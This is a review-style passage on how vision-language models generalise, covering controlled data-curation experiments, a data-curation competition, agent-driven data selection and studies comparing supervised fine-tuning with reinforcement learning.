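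Contamination can move a model above or below the line without changing its ability to handle the shift. Suppose that a VLM would score 75% on a reference benchmark and 63% on a shifted one, which puts it exactly on the line from the ImageNetV2 example. If it had memorised the answers to a random tenth of the reference questions, its reference score would rise to 77.5%. The line would then predict 66% on the shifted benchmark, and the model would appear to have an effective robustness of −3 points. If it had instead memorised a tenth of the shifted questions, its effective robustness would appear to be almost +4 points.

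The COCO result leaves a similar doubt. VLM developers have used COCO images for years, which might explain why its misleading questions were so easy, but Mohammad and Younis could not test this. COCO's scenes may instead be less misleading. Someone choosing a model for new photographs would expect the low error to carry over under the second explanation but not the first.

Comparing many models doesn't by itself show why some are more robust than others. Many released VLMs share an encoder or a language model, so sixty points on a plot may represent far fewer independent cases. The models also differ in size, data and training method at once. If VLMs with RL training were more accurate after a shift than the trend across models predicts, the cause might be RL, or it might be that developers who can afford a long RL stage also buy better data. For CLIP, researchers settled a similar question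 only by training new models on images they had chosen.

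## Experiments that change only the training data

VLM developers can run the same kind of controlled experiment on their own training data. They fix the architecture, the training recipe and the amount of computation, train one model on a baseline dataset and another on a curated one, and subtract:

effect of curation = score with curated data − score with baseline data

If two models differ only in their training data, and the gap between their scores is much larger than the variation between random seeds, the data caused the gap. The comparison does not show why the data helped, because the datasets can differ in topic, difficulty, answer style and closeness to the test all at once, and any of these could explain the higher score.

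### Ten million examples before and after curation

The DatologyAI Team used this design in *20/20 Vision Language Models*. They started from about 10 million single-image examples in MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of training data. The baseline models trained on these examples as they stood. The curated models trained on a version that the team had changed in four ways:

- Deduplication removed repeated images and text, which are common because MAmmoTH-VL merges many older datasets.
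- Mixture design changed the proportions of different kinds of example.
- Filtering removed malformed and uninformative examples, judging the image and the text together.
- Synthesis added generated examples, some of them general and some made for particular types of task.

The team trained every model on 25 billion tokens. Each model combined the same visual encoder with a Qwen3 language model, for a total of roughly 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters. The team ran each main configuration three times and added no separate supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning stage.

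DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in a large effect. It also leaves much of the method out of the paper, including the filter thresholds and the share of synthetic data. It didn't test the four steps separately, so the result applies only to all four combined. The baseline was uncurated data rather than a rival curation method. Computation was matched for training only, which leaves out the computation used to curate and generate the data. If a stronger model wrote the synthetic examples, part of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

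Before training, the team searched both datasets for leaked test questions. They normally removed an example only if its image closely matched a test image and its text contained at least 80% of the test item's short word sequences. If the sales chart from earlier were a test item, they would remove a copy with the same question but keep one with a different question. For tests with no usable text, such as those on locating objects, they compared only the images. They removed 0.19% of the examples.

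This rule guards against training on the test questions, but it does not make every test image new to the models. Both sets of models went through the same check, so leaked questions probably do not explain the difference between them. Curation could still have changed how often the models saw test images paired with other questions. The team also could not remove test material that the language model had memorised in its earlier training.

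For the 2-billion-parameter model, curation raised the average score from 55.1 to 70.5 on the eleven benchmarks whose task types had informed the pipeline. On the nine benchmarks whose task types had not informed it, the average rose from 52.2 to 59.4, and all nine scores improved.

Four of the eleven tests are grounding tests, in which the model must mark the object that a phrase describes. On RefCOCO, one of these four, the score rose from 44.3 to 85.1. Without the four, the average gain on the tuned side falls from 15.4 points to 4.8.

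The DatologyAI Team checked whether the grounding gain was an artefact of scoring. Averaged over three RefCOCO-type tests, the centre of the baseline model's box fell inside the correct region 70% of the time, against 91% for the curated model. When scoring required the boxes to overlap closely, the figures were 15% and 70%. The baseline model usually found the object but drew the box badly. Drawing accurate boxes is a useful skill, but it has little to do with reasoning.

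Grounding also accounts for most of the variation between seeds. The baseline's standard deviation of 2.47 points is an average over nine capabilities. The standard deviation was 14.2 points for grounding and averaged about 1 point for the other eight, so a 4.8-point average gain is probably not noise.

### Where the untuned gain came from

The nine remaining benchmarks are out-of-distribution only relative to the pipeline. Three test questions about the position, depth or distance of objects, and scores on these rose by between 13 and 20.5 points. Scores on the other six rose by 2.3 points on average. Learning to locate objects may well help a model judge which one is nearer or further left, which would be real transfer, but to a closely related skill.

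The team repeated the experiment with longer context lengths, meaning a higher limit on the number of tokens in each training sequence. They report that the overall gain held up, at 11.7, 10.3 and 11.9 points. Averaging their results by type of test gives a different picture:

| Average gain from curation, in points | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (4 tuned tests) | 33.9 | 36.9 | 47.1 |
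| Other tuned tests (7) | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Spatial (3 untuned tests) | 17.2 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| Other untuned tests (6) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| All 20 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 11.9 |

The overall benefit persists largely because the baseline's grounding score on RefCOCO fell from 44 to 13 as the context grew, which widened the gap. On most other kinds of test, the benefit shrank considerably. Even in a well-controlled experiment, the size of the effect can depend on a setting, such as context length, that has no obvious connection to the data.

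BLINK is the strongest case for generalisation. The DatologyAI Team chose it because its questions involve several images, while each of their training examples had only one. The score rose by 3.09 points, from 41.66 to 44.75, and every curated run scored higher than every baseline run. On questions about which point in one image corresponds to a marked point in another, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 39.0%. A model cannot have learned that task directly from single-image examples, although better features for recognising parts of objects could help. At the longer context lengths, BLINK's overall gain fell to 1.6 and 1.2 points.

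Among the nine tests, brand recognition in product photographs is the clearest domain shift. The curated model's accuracy was 36.7%, compared with 31.5% for the baseline, but the baseline's standard deviation across seeds was 4 points. At the longest context length, the curated model scored 2.2 points lower than the baseline.

The untuned set provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning. MathVista, the mathematics test, is in the tuned set. Curation raised MathVista scores by 5.5, 3.8 and 4.6 points at the three model sizes, but it lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score by 2.5 and 0.2 points at the two longer context lengths. DatBench, the company's own test suite, leaves out questions that models can answer without the image. On its maths and logic section, curation raised the score by 2.3 points at the shortest context length and changed it by at most a point at the other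 two.

The length of the answers matters more. The curated model's MathVista answers averaged 2.6 tokens, against 446 for Qwen3-VL-2B, and its answers on the spatial tests and BLINK were a single token. These models answer immediately, without written reasoning, so they are not multimodal reasoning models in the sense used here. Curation clearly improved several of their visual skills, but this study did not test whether it would make a written chain of reasoning carry over to new problems.

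### A competition with a fixed recipe

Independent teams competed under a similar rule at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Oumi (2025), one of the two organisations leading the competition, explained the interest in very small training sets by citing earlier work in which a few carefully chosen examples had greatly improved a model. The original proposal, *DCVLR*, specified training sets of 1,000 or 10,000 examples and a single benchmark, but the final version used ten benchmarks.

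The final DCVLR leaderboard lists eight entries. The winner, from the University of Hawaii at Manoa, scored 46.12%, against a baseline of 38.83%. Four scored below the baseline, one by 18 points. Curation is evidently a risky way to improve a model that has already had a lot of training.

In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026) investigated what had worked in their winning competition entry. They kept the base model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), optimiser, training schedule and evaluation fixed. Their winning set had 1,000 examples, mostly from a collection called Walton. They had chosen Walton partly because its examples were closer than the alternatives to LiveXivTQA in the base model's internal representations. LiveXivTQA, a test with questions about academic papers, supplies 7,913 of the competition's 16,640 questions,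 and entrants knew about it in advance.

The headline gain of more than 7 points came entirely from LiveXivTQA, a test that the team could have tailored its training data to. The winning model scored 74.5% on it, up from 56.8%, while its accuracy on the other nine tests combined fell from about 21.7% to 20.2%. Some tests had stayed hidden until the final evaluation. On the hidden physics questions, accuracy was 9.5% before and after, and on Omni3DBench, a hidden test of spatial reasoning, it dropped from 34.8% to 32.6%.

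Shin and colleagues then varied how they chose the 1,000 examples. To measure difficulty, they had the base model attempt each Walton example 16 times. They got the best results by sampling from examples the model got right at most eight times.

| Accuracy (%) | Questions | Base model | Random Walton examples | Difficult Walton examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveXivTQA | 7,913 | 56.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
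| OlympiadBench | 5,929 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 14.4 |
| Physics | 1,297 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| VMCBench-DEV | 1,000 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Omni3DBench | 501 | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Overall | 16,640 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 49.1 |

Fine-tuning on random examples from Walton produced 9.1 points of the 10.7-point gain, and choosing difficult examples added the other 1.6. Shin and colleagues rightly point out that about 1.1 of those 1.6 points come from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, so LiveXivTQA's weight does not fully explain the extra gain. But fine-tuning on random Walton examples had lowered the OlympiadBench score by 2.2 points, so most of the 3.2-point improvement there only recovered that loss. Selecting only the hardest examples, which the model solved in at most three of 16 attempts, did no better than random selection.

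None of the versions that increased diversity by balancing topics or clusters of similar examples beat selection by difficulty, although the team ran many of these comparisons only once. Using more examples did not help either, at least with this recipe. Training on 10,000 random examples gave 46.7%, slightly less than training on 1,000.

The effect of similarity is harder to judge. Training on Open-R1, which is less similar to LiveXivTQA, still gave 46.4% with difficulty filtering, so a more similar source may add only 2 or 3 points. Training on just 250 random Walton examples raised the LiveXivTQA score to 75.3%. That seems too fast for the model to have learned a new reasoning skill, and it may mostly have learned how to present its answers.

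 Shin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Choosing questions for reinforcement learning

Curation can also mean choosing which problems a model trains on during RL. In *Vision-G1*, Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 46 datasets in eight domains, including charts, web pages, medicine and mathematics. They selected 40,000 of these questions and used them in RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason before answering, so this study does concern a multimodal reasoning model.

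They selected the questions in two ways. The first was an influence score, which compares the changes that two examples would make to the model's weights:

influence(z, z′) ∝ similarity(gradient from z, gradient from z′)

If two examples push the weights in similar directions, training on one should help with the other. Zha and colleagues used this idea to drop examples with low influence on the rest of the training data. They also had the model attempt each question 16 times and kept the questions it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves, because this form of RL relies on differences between good and bad attempts.

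The full model beat its starting point by 8.7 points on MathVista, but that figure combines the effects of RL and selection. A comparison with 40,000 randomly chosen questions comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. Averaged across the seven tests in that comparison, the model scored 57.8% after RL on the selected questions, 53.9% after RL on the random ones and 51.3% before RL. Most of the gain from random questions came from MuirBench, a multi-image test. On the other six tests, random questions left the average almost unchanged, while selected questions raised it by about 4 points. The difficulty filter may explain this advantage, but the random version also dropped the influence-score filter, which could have contributed.

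Zha and colleagues also trained a version on two general reasoning collections, without the domain-specific datasets. It did as well on MathVista but scored 4.0 points lower on VQA-RAD, a radiology test, and 3.2 lower on ChartQAPro, a harder relative of ChartQA. The domain-specific datasets covered medicine and charts, so their similarity to the tests could explain these differences just as well as the diversity they added. ChartQA, VQA-RAD and two other medical datasets were used for both training and testing. The team presumably used separate questions for each but describes no check for overlap.

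LogicVista is better evidence of transfer. The model's score rose by 7.6 points although Zha and colleagues trained it on no dataset dedicated to logical reasoning. Their mathematics category included puzzles about visual patterns, however, so the test was not entirely unlike the training data. Despite the breadth of that data, the model scored 5.2 points lower than before RL on MMMU-Val, which has college-level questions from many subjects.

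### When benchmark scores choose the data

In all these studies, people decided what to try next. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave that job to coding agents, AI systems that can read files, write programs and run them. In the main task of its benchmark, Curation-Bench, an agent picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000. A fixed program trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on them and tests it on eight benchmarks. The agent sees the score on each benchmark, revises its selection and tries again, usually ten times.

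The model averaged 28.8 before training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Ten random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the best of them reached 32.5. Reporting only the best of the ten would therefore have shown a gain of 0.6 points through luck alone. Claude Code, the strongest of the agents without extra guidance, averaged 33.7, counting the best attempt in each session. This is 1.2 points above the best random selection, so the agent probably found something useful for these eight tests.

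Kang and colleagues also ran established selection methods on the same task, which allows a rough comparison of explanations:

| How the method selects 10,000 examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 31.9 |
| D4: removes near-duplicates to increase variety | 32.0 |
| DSIR: matches the wording of the target tests | 32.5 |
| LESS: estimates which examples most improve the target tests | 33.6 |
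| Best agent attempt: difficult examples, minus the noisiest | 34.9 |

Selecting examples for variety alone added almost nothing, and selecting for similar wording added little. Choosing them by their estimated effect on the target tests worked much better. The best result, 34.9, came from an agent required to adapt a published method at every step. It chose examples on which the model made large errors, then removed the most extreme ones, which were often incoherent. But 34.9 was the highest score from several sessions, which averaged 34.0, so it is not a fair measure of how much difficulty matters. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a stronger starting model, an agent that was not required to adapt published methods beat random selection by only 0.4 points.

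In one Claude Code session, the average score rose from 28.95 before training to 33.74 with the best selection of training data, but the gain was uneven. The score on LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, rose from 26.0 to 38.9. Among the visual reasoning tests, MathVista fell from 25.7 to 24.7, MMMU fell from 31.8 to 30.0, and MMStar barely changed. An agent that optimises the average score has no reason to prioritise reasoning if other tests are easier to improve.

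In these experiments, the agent uses benchmark scores to choose training examples, so the scores indirectly affect the model's weights. The benchmark becomes a training signal, alongside the model's errors on the training examples, even if no test question enters the training set. A search for copied questions cannot detect this. The agent only needs to discover that adding examples with text in the image raises one score and that removing examples of another kind lowers a second.

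Kang and colleagues found that average results kept improving when agents had up to 50 attempts, and they take this as a sign that extra computation can make up for a lack of new data. They may be right, but Curation-Bench has no hidden tests, so the same improvement would also appear if the agents were overfitting their selections to the eight visible tests. They list this kind of overfitting among the agents' common failures and recommend held-out tests as a safeguard.

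Human teams can also fit their data to a benchmark, though more slowly. The Hawaii team chose a source close to LiveXivTQA, and DatologyAI generated examples for task types that appear in the benchmarks it tuned for. Both choices are sensible if users will ask similar questions, but they make the scores weak evidence of performance on other questions. The hidden DCVLR tests and the nine benchmarks DatologyAI did not tune for are therefore more informative than the headline averages, but they stop being informative once someone uses their scores to choose the next dataset.

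## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT and RL on the same two tasks, a card game and a navigation task. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes their title as the prevailing view. If that view is right, a developer who wants a robust VLM should put more effort into RL. Several later studies dispute the view, mostly by giving SFT better data.

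### What each method optimises

In SFT, the model receives a question x and a worked answer consisting of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. Training minimises the loss

L_SFT = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + …]

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the worked answer. A token with a probability of 50% adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. The tokens that the model was least likely to write therefore have the strongest influence on training.

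In RL, the model writes its own answers y, and a program gives each one a reward r. Training maximises the average reward

J_RL = Σ p(y | x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In practice the model samples only a few. Every correct answer can earn the full reward, however it is worded, but a model that never reaches a correct answer has no success to build on.

If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can score perfectly on either the SFT or the RL objective while ignoring the rule, so neither objective favours a model that would follow a new one. Any difference in generalisation has to come from how each method changes the model during training. RL strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, which may change the model less. SFT pulls the model towards answers from another source, which can overwrite abilities that the training examples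 don't use.

### A card game and a walk through New York

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards, as text or as an image, and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king give 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. In the rule test, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, so the same cards need a different equation, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. The prompt always states the current rule. In the visual test, the model trains on black suits and is tested on red ones.

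The navigation task, V-IRL, uses street-level photographs. The model follows written directions past named landmarks and chooses a move at each point. In the format shift, it trains with compass directions ("northeast") and then has to use relative ones ("slightly right"). In the visual domain shift, it trains on routes in New York and then has to complete 18 routes in nine cities.

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. The results under each shift were:

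| Shift | Measure (%) | Shared start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | Games solved | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | Games solved | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text | Correct moves | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | Correct moves | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour, images | Games solved | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City, images | Routes completed | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

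SFT lowered all six scores and RL raised them. But after the change in card values, the model trained with RL still failed about 85% of the games, and most of its lead over the SFT model came from the damage that SFT had done. Getting 45% of moves right is also too low an accuracy to complete long routes reliably. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would complete a ten-move route about once in 3,000 attempts. Neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes in that test. The most impressive result came from the change of city, where RL raised the number of completed routes from 3 to 14 of 18 and SFT lowered it to 2.

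Chu and colleagues plot in-distribution results as curves but do not give final values. On the card images, SFT also did worse than RL under the training conditions. Ten further SFT runs, with other learning rates or with parts of the model frozen, showed no upward trend beyond 30%. SFT's low score on red cards therefore partly reflects a failure to learn the task.

The two methods also gave the model different kinds of help. During RL, a checking program flagged wrong equations, and the model could try up to five times. The tests also allowed repeated attempts, and one success was enough. The RL reward included a separate penalty for misreading the cards. The SFT examples, by contrast, showed a correct answer straight away. In the text game, RL improved the OOD score by 6.0 points with ten checks but by only 0.5 with a single check. Practice at correcting mistakes cannot fully explain RL's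 advantage, though, because SFT on examples that included errors and feedback still reduced OOD performance.

RL also depended on SFT. Without initial SFT, every RL run on the text game failed because the model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a checkpoint that SFT had already overfitted, RL could not restore out-of-distribution performance.

### The same prompt every time

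In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure of SFT with two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When they renamed the moves in Sokoban, for example so that A meant up and B meant down, both models' success rates fell from over 90% to zero.

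The models may have learned to ignore the instructions, which had been identical in every training example. A "fake" version of Sokoban tested this with a prompt that specified the new names and a program that accepted only the old ones. Llama succeeded 90% of the time in the fake version, against 92% in the normal one, so it could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old names. Qwen was an exception in the card game, where it solved 23% of games when face cards counted as 5 but only 1% in the fake version.

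The remedy was to vary the instructions during training. In Sokoban, each example assigned four random words to the moves. In the card game, face cards took various values up to 10, always stated in the prompt. Lin and colleagues also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are Llama's results:

| Success rate (%) | Cards, ID | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Sokoban, ID | Moves named by letters | Larger grid, two boxes |
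|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompt | 71 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 91 | 89 | 12 |
| SFT on reasoning, fixed prompt | 96 | 91 | 86 | 99 | 32 | 24 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 99 | 95 | 30 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 43 | 18 | 2 |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves in Sokoban. Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts also resolve the failures reported by Chu and colleagues, but on the original change of card values, success rose only from 0 to 6%. That test changes the rule and also introduces numbers above 10, which never appeared when the model was trained on answers without reasoning. Training on reasoning examples improved success on this test, even with a fixed prompt. The fixed prompt therefore explains the Sokoban result well but only partly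 explains the card game result.

The comparison with RL is less convincing. RL reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban with Llama, so it had not learned the basic task properly. With Qwen it reached 90%, and when moves were named by random symbols it scored 55%, against 22% for SFT on reasoning with a fixed prompt. SFT outperformed RL when it also had varied prompts, but the RL training did not include these. On five-card games, Llama solved 37% with RL and 23% with the best SFT version.

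Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, after it had been trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 answers per question and kept the correct ones, so their best SFT models were imitating the correct answers of an RL-trained model.

### Examples of the right difficulty

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer an explanation based on the difficulty of the training examples. They studied GRPO, a common form of RL. It gives each attempt at a question an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt:

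advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, if two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO in effect skips questions of the kind that Zha and colleagues removed beforehand. SFT has no such filter, so a question that the model always gets wrong still has its full effect on training.

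Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They classed each photograph as easy, medium or hard according to whether the model got all, some or none of eight attempts right, then trained separately on an equal number from each group. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on hard examples raised ImageNet accuracy by 7.1 points but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, by 14.1 points. Training on medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on ImageNet-R.

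They then compared complete training methods and added a grounding task, with Ref-L4 and Lisa as its OOD tests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main training | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on everything | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
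| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

Removing the hard examples let SFT overtake GRPO on average, though by less than Lu and colleagues state. They give SFT's average without those examples as 62.1, but its four scores average 61.1, so the lead is 1.6 points rather than 2.6. On ImageNet-R, every method did worse than the model had done before the main training. The better methods mostly preserved an ability the model already had, which is weaker evidence of generalisation than learning to handle something new.

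Only 13.5% of the examples were hard. Even a 5% share of hard examples lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.7 points, and hard examples also produced much larger updates to the model's weights. One possible reason is that the scoring required the exact ImageNet label. A photograph would count as hard if the model kept using a reasonable synonym, and training on it would teach the model more about ImageNet's vocabulary than about recognition.

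SFT on filtered data did not always score highest. When Lu and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, instead of a small added set, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R and SFT on medium examples scored 45.0%. On school-level science and maths questions and related benchmarks, filtered SFT did best, averaging 55.3% against 53.9% for ordinary SFT and 53.1% for GRPO. Ordinary SFT may have beaten GRPO on these benchmarks because a much larger model had written the worked answers used for training.

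### Covering more ways to solve a problem

SFT often trains on one worked answer per question, while RL trains on several attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined this difference in text-only language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task, including science and planning. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question improved maths scores about as much as RL did, but transferred less well to the other tasks.

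RL had used eight attempts per question, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT dataset to match. Trained on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. With about 98,000 incorrect attempts added, it matched RL. The team suggests that the incorrect attempts may have helped because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. The best dataset took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and gave better transfer than RL itself. As in the Sokoban study, the SFT model that outperformed RL was trained mostly on examples that RL had supplied.

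Some of this apparent generalisation may be the ability to answer in the expected format. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model scored 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model probably lost most of its marks because the scoring program could not find a valid answer. On BBH, another general reasoning test, the SFT model scored 42.1%, almost the same as the RL model's 42.9%.

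Hou and colleagues argue that larger datasets help because they include rarer ways of solving problems, and they support this with a theorem about a simplified model. Each question has K solution methods, each with its own cue in the prompt and its own correct answer. The theorem assumes that:

- In the SFT data, one method accounts for a fixed share of the answers to each question, and the share of every other method shrinks towards zero as K grows.
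- The model has a single attention layer, and its output layer already links each cue to the right answer. Training only changes which parts of the prompt receive attention.
- The vectors that represent the cues and other tokens are all at right angles to each other, and prompts are very long compared with K.
- SFT and RL each make one large update to the weights.

The OOD prompts contain the cue for just one method. For large K, the theorem bounds RL's error by a term of order 1/K³, whichever methods the test uses. SFT does equally well on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers, but its accuracy is at most one half on methods that make up 1/K or less.

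The result holds only in the limit, but for illustration, with K = 100 a method would need about 22% of the training answers to be safe, and one with 1% or less would be in the failing group. At most four methods can each have 22%. Because one method dominates, the others average less than 1/K, so some methods always fall into the failing group. The theorem gives a clear reason why SFT might fail on rare methods. But more data from the same source would leave these shares unchanged, so the theorem doesn't really explain why a larger dataset was enough to match RL. RL's guarantee depends on computing the average reward exactly, whereas real RL estimates it from a handful of attempts, which may never include a rare method.

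### Whether RL changes what the model sees

Chu and colleagues found that further RL made the model better at recognising the cards, while further SFT made it worse. They suggest that the tokens naming the cards have little influence in SFT because the reasoning tokens outnumber them. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SFT.

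Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, looked for changes in the visual encoder. Most of their experiments use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They class DPO as RL, although the model doesn't generate its own answers during training. They compared it with SFT on the preferred answers alone. With one encoder, DPO scored 4.2 points higher than SFT on questions about charts and text in images, but the difference was slight on questions that rely more on knowledge.

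The researchers then detached the encoders and trained a simple classifier on the output of each. ImageNet accuracy was about 2 points higher after DPO than after SFT. GRPO gave a similar result, 53.9% against 52.0% for SFT, but there is no score from before training, so the gap could come from SFT damaging the encoder rather than RL improving it. The DPO experiments are more informative because accuracy rose with the amount of DPO data but not with the amount of SFT data. However, DPO also learned from the rejected answers, and that extra information could account for some of its lead.

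Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) come to a different conclusion in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, success rose from 16% to 78%. They also asked the model simple questions about the images, such as how many holes there were. Across the environments, RL raised accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 points, while SFT on expert moves did not improve it.

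To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal activations. In FrozenLake, the accuracy of probes on the encoder stayed between 66% and 69% throughout RL, while the accuracy of probes on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The model had apparently become better at using visual information that the encoder already provided. A second experiment supports this interpretation. When the team increased the original model's attention to image tokens without changing its weights, its accuracy at counting holes rose from 28.9% to 33.9%.

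The two findings are compatible. A 2-point change in the encoder, like the one in Song's experiments, could easily go unnoticed among probe results that vary by 3 points. The tests also differ, so a model can get better at counting holes without getting better at classifying ImageNet photographs.

The reward may matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception* reports that ordinary RL improves reasoning more than perception, because a reward for the final answer depends more on correct reasoning. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) finds the same imbalance across several models and algorithms. But in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored an average of 79.2% on perception after RL that targeted perception, compared with 77.2% after SFT on captions. The penalty for misread cards may also help explain why card recognition improved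 in the original study.

### How much of the claim survives

SFT on bare answers with a fixed prompt generalises badly. Lin and colleagues confirmed this, although they argued against the broader claim that SFT itself generalises badly. Their results, and those of Lu and Hou, show that better data can prevent much of the failure, so it is not inherent to the SFT formula.

The algorithm still matters, because RL produces much of its own training data. The answers are in the model's own style, the model answers each question several times and, with GRPO, it learns little from questions that are far too hard. The successful versions of SFT copy one or more of these features. Two of them also trained models to imitate others that had been through RL, so they show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that RL was unnecessary.

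In one experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the training data the same but added a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success with letters as move names rose from 0 to 48%, while its ID success fell from 92% to 77%. Staying close to the original model apparently protects some of its ability to follow new instructions but makes it learn the task less well. This plausibly explains part of RL's advantage, but varied prompts worked much better than the penalty.

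The prompt cannot explain the result when the city changed, because the rules and instructions stayed the same. Lin's and Hou's experiments use no images, and Lu's visual tests involve naming and locating objects, so none of them directly tests the most striking visual result. Settling the question would require comparing SFT and RL on the same navigation routes, with reasoning examples that don't come from an RL-trained model.

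Neither method is consistently better on broader visual reasoning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four Qwen VLMs on problems from the same sources. On four maths benchmarks, SFT beat GRPO for the three weaker models (47.7% to 45.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B, for example). GRPO was slightly ahead for the strongest model, by 54.2% to 53.6%, and another form of RL reached 56.0%. The worked answers used for SFT came partly from a 32-billion-parameter model, so SFT had a teacher model that RL lacked. On five visual benchmarks that need little reasoning, all the trained versions of the strongest model scored below the original's average of 69.3%. Yu and colleagues also found that GRPO's reward could keep rising while accuracy on held-out maths benchmarks fell.

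Robot control provides better evidence for RL. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which RL succeeded on about 75% of OOD tasks and SFT on about 55%. A stronger SFT run narrowed the gap but remained clearly behind. In the earlier study, however, RL also led on ID tasks, by 94% to 78%. As with the image classifiers, higher ID accuracy may account for most of the OOD advantage, leaving little effective robustness.

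The main comparisons use models with at most 11 billion parameters, usually trained on one narrow kind of task. One reason to expect different results from larger models is that they get more questions right at the start, so RL has more successes to reinforce. Yu's results fit this pattern, but they cover only four related models, which is too few to establish it.

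## Synthetic tasks with known rules

In a synthetic task, such as the card game or Sokoban, a program generates every problem from rules that the researchers chose. They know the correct rule and exactly which problems they used for fine-tuning, and they can change one thing at a time, such as the size of a maze. They rarely have this knowledge or control with charts collected from the web.

### One map in four formats

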